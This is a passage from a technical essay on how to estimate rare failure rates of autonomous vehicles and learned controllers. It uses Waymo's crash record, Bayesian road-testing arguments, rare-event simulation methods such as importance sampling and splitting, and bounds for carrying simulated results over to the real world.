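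Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for road deaths. With 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that it is at least as safe. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles.

A single failure changes the least favourable prior. The 90% moves to the lowest rate that the hardware could achieve, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in a quadrillion miles. A car that good would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car belongs to the bad 10%. To show fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, they need 3.9 billion miles, compared with about 1.15 billion by the exact limit.

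The reduction in road testing therefore depends on the starting figure of 90%. That figure might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. But an assessor who starts at 95% needs no road testing at all, which is a reason to be suspicious of high starting figures. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) warns that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

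### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the largest published record of driving without a human driver, reporting 271.3 million miles in five US areas through June 2026. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on similar streets. The 0.01 figure is too heavily rounded to calculate the number of crashes, but Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes than expected for human drivers, a 94.82% reduction. These figures imply that Waymo had 3 such crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers across all five areas.

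The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.62 to 8.77, so Waymo's true rate could lie between 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles, a fourteenfold range. Even the top of that range is 85% below the human benchmark, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Less severe crashes give a much more precise estimate because there are more of them. Waymo had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with the 1,024 the benchmark predicts, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear crashes, the type most relevant to the braking example. Waymo had 88 injury crashes of this type, 48% fewer than the expected 169, and they made up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

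Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Any number of its 3 serious crashes could have been fatal. If none were, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and if all three were, it would be 2.9. The US average is 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, but this is a rough comparison because it counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo's 271 million miles show a large drop in injuries, but even if nobody had died, they would barely show parity with the US average on deaths.

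Splitting crash data by city also makes small counts look like stronger evidence of safety than they are. Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in Atlanta over 5.4 million miles through March, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2. Human drivers would also have had none 30% of the time by chance.

### Is the comparison fair?

Koopman and Widen's objections about drunk drivers and old cars apply here too. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. It answers the objection about old cars better, with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

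Drunk driving probably doesn't explain the gap either. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal US crashes. If the share were the same for serious crashes in Waymo's cities, excluding the alcohol-related ones would cut the expected 58 to about 34, still eleven times Waymo's 3.

The benchmark for minor injuries depends on an estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes its advantage there look smaller. It adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

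I worry more about what the comparison leaves out. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles, and the cities it covers get little snow. It also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. This is consistent with how police data count vehicles, but if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it hit each other, the crash isn't counted against Waymo. A system can also have few crashes overall and still have a specific fault, like those behind Waymo's recalls.

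Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles between areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. This is decent evidence that Waymo would perform similarly in similar cities, but not that it would do so on freeways or ice.

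The statistics also assume that encounters are independent. If the braking fleet's encounters come in groups of ten that share the same weather and light, and the controller either handles a whole group or fails all of it, then 300,000 encounters count as only 30,000 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A year without failures may also have lacked the conditions in which many cars would have failed together. Driving in more seasons and cities might expose the fleet to those conditions, but adding cars on the same roads would not.

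### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases. It argues that dividing them by release would leave too few miles for statistical analysis, that researchers pool data in the same way for other safety technology, and that it assesses each new release separately before deployment. The pooled figure is a fair measure of the fleet's record so far, but using it to forecast the current release's safety requires assuming that updates don't make the system less safe.

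An analysis that Waymo (2026) published in March covered 170 million miles and reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes. By the end of June, the record had grown to 271 million miles and the reduction to 95%. Both percentages are consistent with 3 serious crashes, so all 3 probably happened in the first 170 million miles. If the crash rate had stayed the same, there would still have been a 17% chance of no serious crashes in the next 101 million miles, which is too high to show that newer releases are safer.

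At Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week, it takes about three and a half weeks (14 million miles) without a serious crash to show that a new release is safer than human drivers. Showing that it is as safe as Waymo's own record takes about 68 weeks (271 million miles). An update could make the cars several times more dangerous than before, and the crash statistics might not reveal it for months.

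Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Trusting a program as much after a fix as before it requires confidence that the fix introduced no new fault, which in their view only a long run without failure can give. This confidence is harder to gain for learned controllers, because retraining a network to recognise low trailers may also change how it responds to motorcycles.

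Discarding all the old evidence would still be wasteful. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to include the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. With complete confidence, every old mile counts in full. At 99% confidence, a car whose earlier version passed with 69 million miles needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed. When confidence is incomplete, the least favourable prior includes the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not. Clean miles on the old version cannot rule this out, and past a certain point, more of them make it more plausible and so increase the testing the new version needs.

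The same method applies when unchanged software moves to a new area. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which the new area has fewer adverse situations and the assessor is 90% confident that the risk there is no higher. In this example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area replace only about 120 in the new one.

If the braking controller passed its test with the 83,000 encounters from the earlier example, and the assessor is 99% confident in an update, the new version needs about 24,000 more encounters without a collision, which takes six weeks. At 80% confidence, it needs about 219,000, which takes 55 weeks. A maker that updates every month would replace each version after about 17,000 encounters, before it reached either total. On their own, those 17,000 encounters can only support a claim of about 1 failure in 5,800.

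## Finding rare failures in simulation and estimating their frequency

A simulator can put the braking controller through dangerous encounters far faster than the fleet meets them, and without hurting anyone. Testers use simulators for three tasks. The first, which engineers call falsification, is to look for any failure, usually in order to repair it or retrain the controller on it. The second is to look for the most likely failure, to decide what to repair first. The third is to estimate the total probability of failure, which a target of 1 in 100,000 refers to.

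Finding a failure in simulation, even the most likely one, may not show how often the system fails. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, point out that any car can crash because of another driver, so finding one crash proves little about how safe the car is. The most likely failure can also be a small share of the total probability. If one kind of collision has a probability of 1 in a million and 500 others have a probability of 1 in 10 million each, the total is 51 in a million, and the most likely kind accounts for about 2% of it.

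### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest way to estimate the total, called plain Monte Carlo, is to draw encounters at random from the assumed distribution, run them and count the failures. With N runs and a failure probability p, the typical error as a fraction of p is

relative error ≈ √( (1 − p) / (N p) )

For rare failures, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so 10% precision takes about 100 failures. If a braking controller fails once in 10,000 encounters, that means simulating about a million encounters, or about 10 million if it fails once in 100,000.

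How long a million runs takes depends on the simulator. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020), each run of a car-racing simulation took up to a minute. At a minute per run, a million runs would take almost two years on one computer or a week on a hundred. A manufacturer could do that once, but probably not for every software update. The faster methods all concentrate the runs on dangerous encounters, and to estimate a probability they have to correct for that oversampling.

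### Searching for a failure

Directed search can save many simulated episodes, as Uesato and colleagues showed with a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They trained a second neural network to predict from the starting pose whether the controller would fail. The finished controller failed too rarely to provide examples, so they used failures of earlier, weaker versions, already recorded during training. The search drew a batch of random starting poses, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell.

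In the median case across five controllers, this took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. On a simulated driving task, it took 5 instead of about 1,000. The speedup in time was smaller because training the predictor took 70 minutes for the humanoid, but the total was still only 76 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

A simpler method is to rerun the starting poses that caused falls during training. It needed about 10,000 episodes in the median case. It found no failures for one controller, because that controller had learned to handle those poses but still had other weaknesses. The predictor has a related limitation, since it works only if the finished controller fails in roughly the same ways as its weaker predecessors.

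Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure. It uses reinforcement learning, but the learner controls the disturbances instead of the machine. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, give its reward at each step as the sum of three terms:

reward = log p(x) + progress towards failure + bonus for reaching failure

Here x is the disturbance the learner chose, and p(x) is its probability in real operation. The first term penalises unlikely disturbances. Because the logarithms add up over the run, their total reflects the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. The second term, such as how many metres the gap to the car ahead has shrunk, guides the learner before it finds a failure.

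Suppose the braking controller averages its last ten distance readings and crashes if their errors add up to six standard deviations. One reading could be off by six standard deviations while the other nine are exact, or all ten could be off by 0.6 in the same direction. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the ten small errors are about 11 million times as likely as the single large one. Stress testing that looks for the most likely failure would therefore lead engineers to the small, persistent error, whereas a search for any failure might stop at the single large one.

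Researchers have applied the method to systems including aircraft collision-avoidance software, flight management systems and pedestrian avoidance in autonomous cars, but it doesn't give the total probability of failure. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, add that such searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored.

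### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the real failure probability from a deliberately biased test. Suppose the braking controller collides only in low sun, which affects 1 encounter in 1,000, and that it collides in a tenth of those encounters. Its failure probability is then 1 in 10,000. If the tester sets half of all runs in low sun, about 5% of runs end in a collision. Low sun is 500 times as common in the test as on the road, so each collision should count as only 1/500 of a collision.

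In general, if p(x) is the probability of an encounter x in real operation and q(x) is its probability in the test, the weight of a run is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the number of runs. In this example, 1,000 runs produce about 50 collisions with a weight of 0.002 each, which gives 0.1 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The typical error is 14%. Plain simulation would need about 530,000 runs to match it.

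The estimate is correct on average as long as every encounter that can end in failure has some chance of appearing in the test. Its precision depends on the choice of q, which statisticians call the proposal. The ideal proposal is

q*(x) = p(x) / P(fail) if x ends in failure, and 0 otherwise

With this proposal, every run fails and has the same weight, P(fail), so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can use it directly, because it requires knowing the failure probability and which encounters fail, but a good proposal should resemble it.

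Renganathan and Booth (2026) point out in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that a bad proposal distribution can be worse than plain simulation. If the proposal distribution makes a dangerous encounter rarer than it is on the road, that encounter has a weight above 1, and the estimate jumps whenever it occurs. Lipkis and Agogino warn that an estimated probability can even exceed 1.

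### Learning a proposal

The tester in the example already knew about low sun. The cross-entropy method finds a proposal automatically. It starts with the real distribution, runs a batch of encounters and picks out the most dangerous 1%, judged by a continuous measure such as time to collision. It then adjusts the proposal to make encounters like these more probable, weighting each one by p/q so that likely dangers count for more than far-fetched ones. The next batch comes from the new proposal and is more dangerous, so its worst 1% are closer to failure. After enough rounds, failures are common, and a final batch provides the estimate. ("Cross-entropy" is the measure of mismatch between the proposal and the ideal one that each round tries to reduce.)

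O'Kelly and colleagues applied this method to a learned driver on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of a Californian highway, with five other cars controlled by neural networks that imitated recorded human drivers. The method could change the other cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as about 400 of the networks' parameters. It learned to box the test car in and to make the cars behind it about 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, because they measured time to collision from the centre of the car, and a sideswipe gets closer to the centre than a front or rear collision. The choice of danger measure therefore affects which failures the method finds.

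O'Kelly and colleagues report that sampling from a learned proposal distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, but that comparison leaves out the runs used to learn the proposal. For a driver that relied on laser scans, they estimated how often the time to collision fell below 0.14 seconds. With 100,000 runs each, the learned proposal gave 19.8 per million, with a standard error of 8.9, and plain simulation gave 20 per million, with a standard error of 14. Learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs for plain simulation would have reduced its standard error to about 5.7.

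The trade-off was better for a second driver, which used camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. O'Kelly and colleagues had already tuned the method, so they spent only 20,000 runs on learning the proposal and 50,000 on the estimate. The standard error was 18 per million, compared with 46 per million for 50,000 plain runs. Learning a proposal is therefore more attractive when the tester can reuse settings from earlier tuning.

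The cross-entropy method needs a continuous measure of danger. If the tester knows only whether the humanoid fell, the first batch will almost certainly contain no falls, leaving nothing to adjust the proposal towards. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by building the proposal from their failure predictor. If a starting pose x leads to a fall with probability f(x), the best proposal is proportional to p(x)√f(x). The square root is needed because the same pose can lead to different outcomes. A pose that fails 1% of the time should have a tenth of the priority of an equally likely pose that always fails.

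This method took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. That 34-fold reduction is much smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction for finding a single fall, because an estimate has to cover every way the humanoid can fall. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid's controller, plain testing recorded no falls for 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. Their method picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one plain testing would have picked on average.

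Long runs cause a further difficulty, because the weight of a run is a product over all its time steps. If the proposal makes each disturbance 10% less likely than in reality, a run of 100 steps has a weight of about 38,000. Delecki and colleagues deal with this by letting the proposal depend on the current state s:

w = [ d(x₁|s₁) / q(x₁|s₁) ] × … × [ d(x_T|s_T) / q(x_T|s_T) ]

d is the real distribution of disturbances and q is the proposal, which a small neural network computes afresh at each step. The network has to learn only what kind of push is dangerous in the current state, instead of a whole sequence of pushes. On a pole balancing upright, for example, it learned to push the pole further in whichever direction it was already leaning. All of 200 plain runs were safe, while 200 runs with the learned proposal included falls in both directions.

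To train the network, Delecki and colleagues keep a set of runs and repeatedly draw a candidate replacement for each one from the current proposal. A candidate is more likely to be accepted if it is closer to failure or more probable in reality. They then fit the network to the resulting set of runs. Across four simulated systems, they report more accurate estimates than those from plain simulation and earlier forms of importance sampling.

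### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several common ones, each of which takes few runs to estimate. It doesn't need a proposal distribution. For the braking controller, the measure of danger can be the smallest gap to the car ahead during an encounter.

The tester runs 1,000 random encounters and picks out the closest 100, which all come within, say, 6 metres. The chance of coming that close is therefore about a tenth. The tester discards the other 900 and makes ten copies of each of the 100. Small random changes, such as making the car ahead brake slightly harder, turn the copies into new encounters. A change stands only if the gap still falls below 6 metres, and less probable changes are more likely to be rejected, so that the encounters keep their natural proportions. The result is 1,000 typical encounters that come within 6 metres. A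 tenth of those come within 3 metres, and after another round of copying, a tenth of the new encounters come within 1 metre. In the fourth and last stage, a tenth of the runs end in a collision. The estimate is

P(fail) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

The whole test took 4,000 runs. In the ideal case, where all runs within a stage are independent, each stage adds 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, to the squared relative error. The four stages add 0.036, so the relative error is √0.036, or about 19%. Plain simulation would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision. The estimated failure rate is ten times the controller's target of 1 in 100,000, and an error of 19% is far too small to change the conclusion that the controller misses its target.

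Real tests fall short of the ideal case. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, note that the runs in each stage depend on one another because many are variations on the same few originals. Small changes may also produce too little variety if the dangerous encounters form an irregular or scattered set.

Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha and colleagues developed, softens the cutoffs. In splitting, a run that comes within 5.9 metres counts in full and one that comes within 6.1 doesn't count at all. Neural bridge sampling instead gives every run a weight that falls off gradually with its distance from failure:

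ρₖ(x) = p(x) × exp( −βₖ m(x) )

m(x) is the margin by which the run avoids failure, or 0 if it fails. β is 0 in the first stage, which therefore uses the real distribution, and rises until most of the weight is on failures. In each stage, the algorithm copies promising runs and then changes them. It can use the gradient of m, the direction in which a small change reduces the margin fastest, so it doesn't depend on random changes alone.

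Splitting multiplies the fractions of runs that pass each stage. Here, the equivalent of such a fraction is the ratio of the total weights Z of two successive distributions, which the algorithm estimates from the runs of both stages:

Zₖ / Zₖ₋₁ = (average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁) over stage k−1) / (average of √(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ) over stage k)

This works well only if the two sets of runs overlap. A neural network learns to transform each set into a standard bell-shaped distribution so that they overlap more. The final estimate is the product of all the ratios and the fraction of last-stage runs that fail.

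Sinha and colleagues compared the methods at equal budgets of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls, with ten trials each. They reported squared errors, so the typical errors below are the square roots of their figures.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
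| Rocket landing, design 2 | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car racing, controller 1 | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Car racing, controller 2 | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

An error of about 100% is no better than always estimating zero, which plain simulation often does when failures are this rare. Splitting helped greatly with the rockets, where the disturbances were gusts of wind, but hardly at all with car racing. On the hill-climbing task it did worse than plain simulation, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the very irregular shape of the failure region. Luck may also have contributed, since plain simulation's 49% error over ten trials was probably lower than it would usually be. In theory, its error on this task with 100,000 runs is 79%.

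The racing results also show why tail risk must be estimated separately from average performance. Both controllers use neural networks to steer from camera images, and their average scores were nearly equal, at 903 and 899. Yet the controller that averaged 903 had catastrophically low scores two to three times as often as the other. Detecting this difference required either neural bridge sampling or 2 million plain simulation runs.

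Path sampling replaces the separate stages with a continuous transition. Lipkis and Agogino, who work at NASA, use a number θ that runs from 0 to 1:

q_θ(x) = p(x) × exp( β d(x) / ln θ )

d(x) is the closest that a run comes to failure, and β is a scaling constant. For aircraft, d could be the smallest distance between any two planes in the simulated airspace. When θ is close to 0, the exponential is about 1 and q_θ is the real distribution. As θ approaches 1, the weight of every run that avoids failure shrinks to nothing. The logarithm of the failure probability is then an average over random values of θ and over runs drawn from q_θ:

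ln P(fail) = −E[ β d(x) / ( θ (ln θ)² ) ]

The algorithm draws these runs by starting from the most likely failure, which adaptive stress testing has already found, and making a long series of small random changes. Without this starting point, it might spend most of its time getting close to a failure.

The method estimates the logarithm of the failure probability, so an error in the logarithm multiplies or divides the probability. With a standard error of 0.2, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 has a typical range of 1 in 12,200 to 1 in 8,200, and the estimate can never exceed 1. Lipkis and Agogino illustrate the method with aircraft collision-avoidance software, but they tested it on two simple example problems. They found that it slightly overestimated the probability, which is safer than underestimating it, and that the bias shrank as they added samples.

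### Missed failure modes

If a test never samples one of the ways the controller fails, it can greatly underestimate the failure rate. This is more dangerous than a slight overestimate, which creates some extra work for the maker.

Suppose that the braking controller also fails to see unlit trailers. These too appear in 1 encounter in 1,000, and the controller hits a tenth of them, so its true failure probability is 2 in 10,000. The tester knows only about low sun and uses the same test as before, with half of the 1,000 runs in low sun and the rest in ordinary conditions. Such a test includes an average of 0.5 trailer encounters and 0.05 trailer collisions, and about 95% of such tests contain no trailer collision. In those tests, the estimated failure probability is about 1 in 10,000, half the true value, with a reported error of 14%.

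Nearly all the other tests contain one trailer collision. Trailers are about half as common in the test as on the road, so this collision has a weight of about 2, the same as 1,000 low-sun collisions combined. It raises the estimate to 21 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a maker who runs the test once will almost certainly get a figure that looks precise and is too low. The reported error can't account for trailer collisions, because the tester calculates it from the same runs, which contain none.

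When a test hits a neglected failure mode, a few runs carry most of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures this imbalance. For 50 collisions with a weight of 0.002 and one with a weight of 2, it is 1.1, so the 51 collisions provide little more information than one would. If the test misses the mode completely, the weights show no sign of the problem.

Testers can also repeat the search from different starting points and compare the answers. Disagreement clearly indicates a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because every search may find the same obvious failure. In the trailer example, about 19 of 20 repeats would agree, and a careless tester might discard the other one as an outlier.

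The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may include a case of this. For the camera-based driver, the learned proposal gave estimates 33% to 56% lower than plain simulation at all four danger thresholds. For the laser-based driver, its estimates were lower at three of the four. At a time to collision below 0.19 seconds, for example, it gave 1,080 per million with a standard error of 95, while 1.3 million plain runs gave 1,330 with a standard error of 32. One possible explanation is that the proposal for the laser-based driver was trained on a stricter threshold of 0.14 seconds, and milder close calls may happen in other ways. The differences could also be due to chance, especially since estimates at different thresholds rely on the same runs.

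Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator will often underestimate the failure rate if the predictor underestimates the risk from some starting poses. They expect the predictor to overestimate risk instead, because it learned from weaker controllers. They also suggest running plain simulation alongside and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of simulation. The accuracy of their estimates is good evidence that the method covered the humanoid's main failure modes, but they could check it only because they had run 20 million plain episodes, and a developer who could run that many wouldn't need the faster method.

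More recent work tries to broaden the search. Helal and Elvira explain that a single proposal that keeps moving to the most promising sample can settle on one failure mode and neglect the others, so they run several proposals at once and calculate each sample's weight from the mixture of all of them. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, start with a mixture of about 20 components and remove redundant ones during the search. They also add a heavy-tailed component, which places some samples far from any known failure, and gradually reduce its share.

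For slow simulators, engineers often use a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's output. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes using a surrogate to guide the search for failures. The surrogate's predictions are least uncertain near inputs that have already been simulated, so the search may neglect other regions. Renganathan and Booth keep the search exploring by mixing the real distribution of inputs into their proposal distribution throughout, and they prove that it eventually finds every failure region. However, the proof applies only in the limit of endless sampling, and the method is meant to need only hundreds of runs. A few hundred runs will most likely miss an isolated failure mode that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, unless the surrogate happens to direct the search towards it.

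### An upper limit that allows for missed failures

Dietrich and colleagues, in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit on the failure probability that remains valid even if the proposal is poor. They draw a share α of the runs from a proposal s that targets suspected failures, and the rest from the real distribution p:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x)

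Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. Because q is never smaller than (1 − α) p, no weight can exceed W = 1 / (1 − α), which is 2 for an even mixture. A failure mode that the proposal misses still appears in the test at 1 − α times its natural rate.

This cap on the weights makes it possible to calculate an upper limit. If β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, then with probability at least 1 − β

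P(fail) ≤ Z + √( 2V ln(2/β) / n ) + 7 W ln(2/β) / ( 3(n − 1) )

n is the number of runs. Z is the importance-sampling estimate, and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, in which a safe run counts as 0 and a failed run as its weight. If the proposal targets the failures well, V is small and the limit is close to the estimate. The last term allows for failures that the test may have missed. It depends on the largest weight that could have occurred, whether or not it did.

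Dietrich and colleagues tested the limit on two systems. One was a car that has to brake behind another, and its failure probability was about 1 in 118. They calculated a set of starting distances and speeds that would be safe if the car braked hard, at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that braked at only 3. The failures lay in a thin strip at the edge of the set, where random starting points rarely fall. As the number of runs, n, grew, the gap between the limit and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the gap for the exact binomial limit from plain simulation shrank only in proportion to 1/√n.

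The other system was the drone described earlier, which has a failure probability of about 0.0137. The region they had marked as dangerous left out some of the failures, so they used a cautious mixture with only 15% of runs from the proposal. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error, their upper limit on the failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for plain simulation. Their margin above the true value was several times smaller, but plain simulation's limit was only about 4% too high, which is hardly a problem in practice.

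Failures in both systems were common, and the advantage shrinks as they become rarer. If there are no failures at all, Z and V are zero and only the last term remains. At 95% confidence with an even mixture, it is

7 × 2 × ln(40) / (3n) ≈ 17/n

This bound is much weaker than the 3/n that the rule of three gives for plain simulation. Showing that a controller meets a target of 1 in 100,000 would take 1.7 million failure-free runs instead of 300,000.

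The last term doesn't shrink as the proposal improves, so it limits what importance sampling can achieve here. If a controller fails once in 10,000 encounters and the proposal matches its failures perfectly, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.17 in 10,000 after a million runs with an even mixture. A million plain runs with the expected 100 failures give 1.18 in 10,000, so even a perfect proposal barely lowers the limit. With 10 million runs, the limits are 1.02 in 10,000 for the mixture and 1.05 for plain runs.

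For the 1,000 runs in the trailer example, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 58. The more precise estimate of 1 in 10,000, with an error of 14%, depended on low sun being the only danger. If nothing else is known about the controller, ruling out an unexpected failure mode with a probability above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs under ordinary conditions, however the tester chooses the other runs. At a minute per run, a hundred computers would need about two days, so the maker can use importance sampling or splitting to measure the known failure modes precisely and also use plain simulation to look for others.

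## Carrying a simulated estimate over to the real world

A run of 300,000 simulated encounters without a failure shows that the braking controller meets its target in the simulator. Applying that result to real roads also requires assuming that the simulator behaves enough like the real system and that its mix of operating conditions matches the real one. If low sun is rarer in the simulator than on the road, the estimated failure rate will be too low even if every simulated encounter ends as it would in reality. Both assumptions appear in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment.

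### Errors in physics and sensors

A simulated car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. If the real car's brakes are 4% weaker, it needs 26. The extra metre matters because close calls are more common than collisions. In the splitting example, 1 encounter in 10,000 ended in a collision, but 1 in 1,000 came within a metre of a collision. If the simulated gaps may be off by up to a metre, the same runs support only the claim that at most 1 real encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision.

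Engineers can measure such errors by starting the real machine and the simulator in the same state and giving them the same commands. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses the largest difference found in N random comparisons as the limit on the error. By the rule of three, the chance that a new comparison exceeds this limit is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence, so reducing it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 comparisons. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit that varies with the machine's state and the command and holds for all states with a stated probability. This limit applies to the average response over random disturbances, so the error during a single rare gust could still exceed it.

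A small average error in the simulator doesn't guarantee an accurate collision rate either. In the splitting example, 0.09% of encounters came within a metre without a collision. If the simulator overstated the distance by a metre in only these encounters, the real collision rate would be ten times the simulated one, yet the average error over all encounters would be less than a millimetre. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) analyses worst cases of this kind. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which outcomes have to shift to turn one distribution into another.

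### Dangerous conditions at the wrong frequency

Now suppose that every simulated encounter ends as it would on the road, and only the frequencies are wrong. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A collision is an event, so

P_real(fail) ≤ P_sim(fail) + d

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that, in the worst case, probability moves to the outcome with the highest loss. Here, that means a share d of all encounters changes from safe stops to collisions.

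If d is 0.001, no simulated frequency is off by more than a tenth of a percentage point. That would be very accurate for everyday conditions, but it allows 100 extra collisions per 100,000 encounters when the target allows 1. Even if the simulator produced no collisions, d would have to be below 1 in 100,000 to meet the target. Showing this takes at least 300,000 recorded encounters, because a shorter record could easily miss a condition that occurs once in 100,000. But the records can come from human-driven cars, which encounter the same weather and trailers. The maker can also reuse most of the records for every software version.

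A limit on the density ratio is far more useful. If no encounter is more than Γ times as likely on the road as in the simulator, then

P_real(fail) ≤ Γ × P_sim(fail)

With a Γ of 2, the simulated failure probability has to be below 1 in 200,000, which takes 600,000 failure-free runs.

To compare the two limits, suppose that low sun affects 1 encounter in 1,000 in the simulator but 1 in 500 on the road, and that the controller collides in a tenth of those encounters in both settings. The failure probability is then 1 in 10,000 in the simulator and 2 in 10,000 on the road. The table shows what the maker could conclude from different measures of the simulator's error.

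| Measure of the mismatch | Value | Upper limit on the real failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.001 | 11 in 10,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.001 | 4.2 in 10,000 |
| Largest density ratio | 2 | 2 in 10,000 |

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative error in the frequencies. If it is at most ρ and the simulated failure probability is p, the real failure probability is at most p + √(ρp(1 − p)). The formula depends only on p and ρ because, by a simplification in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026), there is always a worst case in which the probabilities of all failing encounters rise by one factor and those of all safe encounters fall by another.

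The density ratio gives the best limit but is the hardest to establish, because it has to hold for every combination of conditions that could lead to a failure. A year of the fleet's records would contain about 416 encounters in low sun, enough to estimate how often low sun occurs to within about 10%, but only about 8 of those encounters would involve a motorcycle. If the simulator leaves out a condition, the ratio is infinite and the limit is useless.

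*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives bounds on failure probability, VaR and CVaR that allow for mismatch between simulation and reality, but the engineer must specify how much. Mismatch is harder to account for when losses have no upper limit. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) proves that the distributions within a fixed divergence of the assumed one always include some with heavier tails. For some common divergences, they can include distributions with an infinite average loss.

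### Paired testing

Instead of assuming a limit on the simulator's error, a maker can measure how much it changes the results. In paired testing, engineers run n encounters both in reality and in the simulator, and N more in the simulator only. If Y is a real result and f the simulated one, then

estimate = (average of f over the N extra runs) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

If a robot succeeds in 90% of the extra simulated runs, but does 5 percentage points worse in reality than in simulation across the pairs, the estimate is 85%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. A close relative, the method of control variates, multiplies f by a factor chosen to make the variance as small as possible:

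variance = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)) × Var(Y)

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. An estimate from real tests alone has variance Var(Y)/n, so the simulator helps only to the extent that it predicts which real runs will go well.

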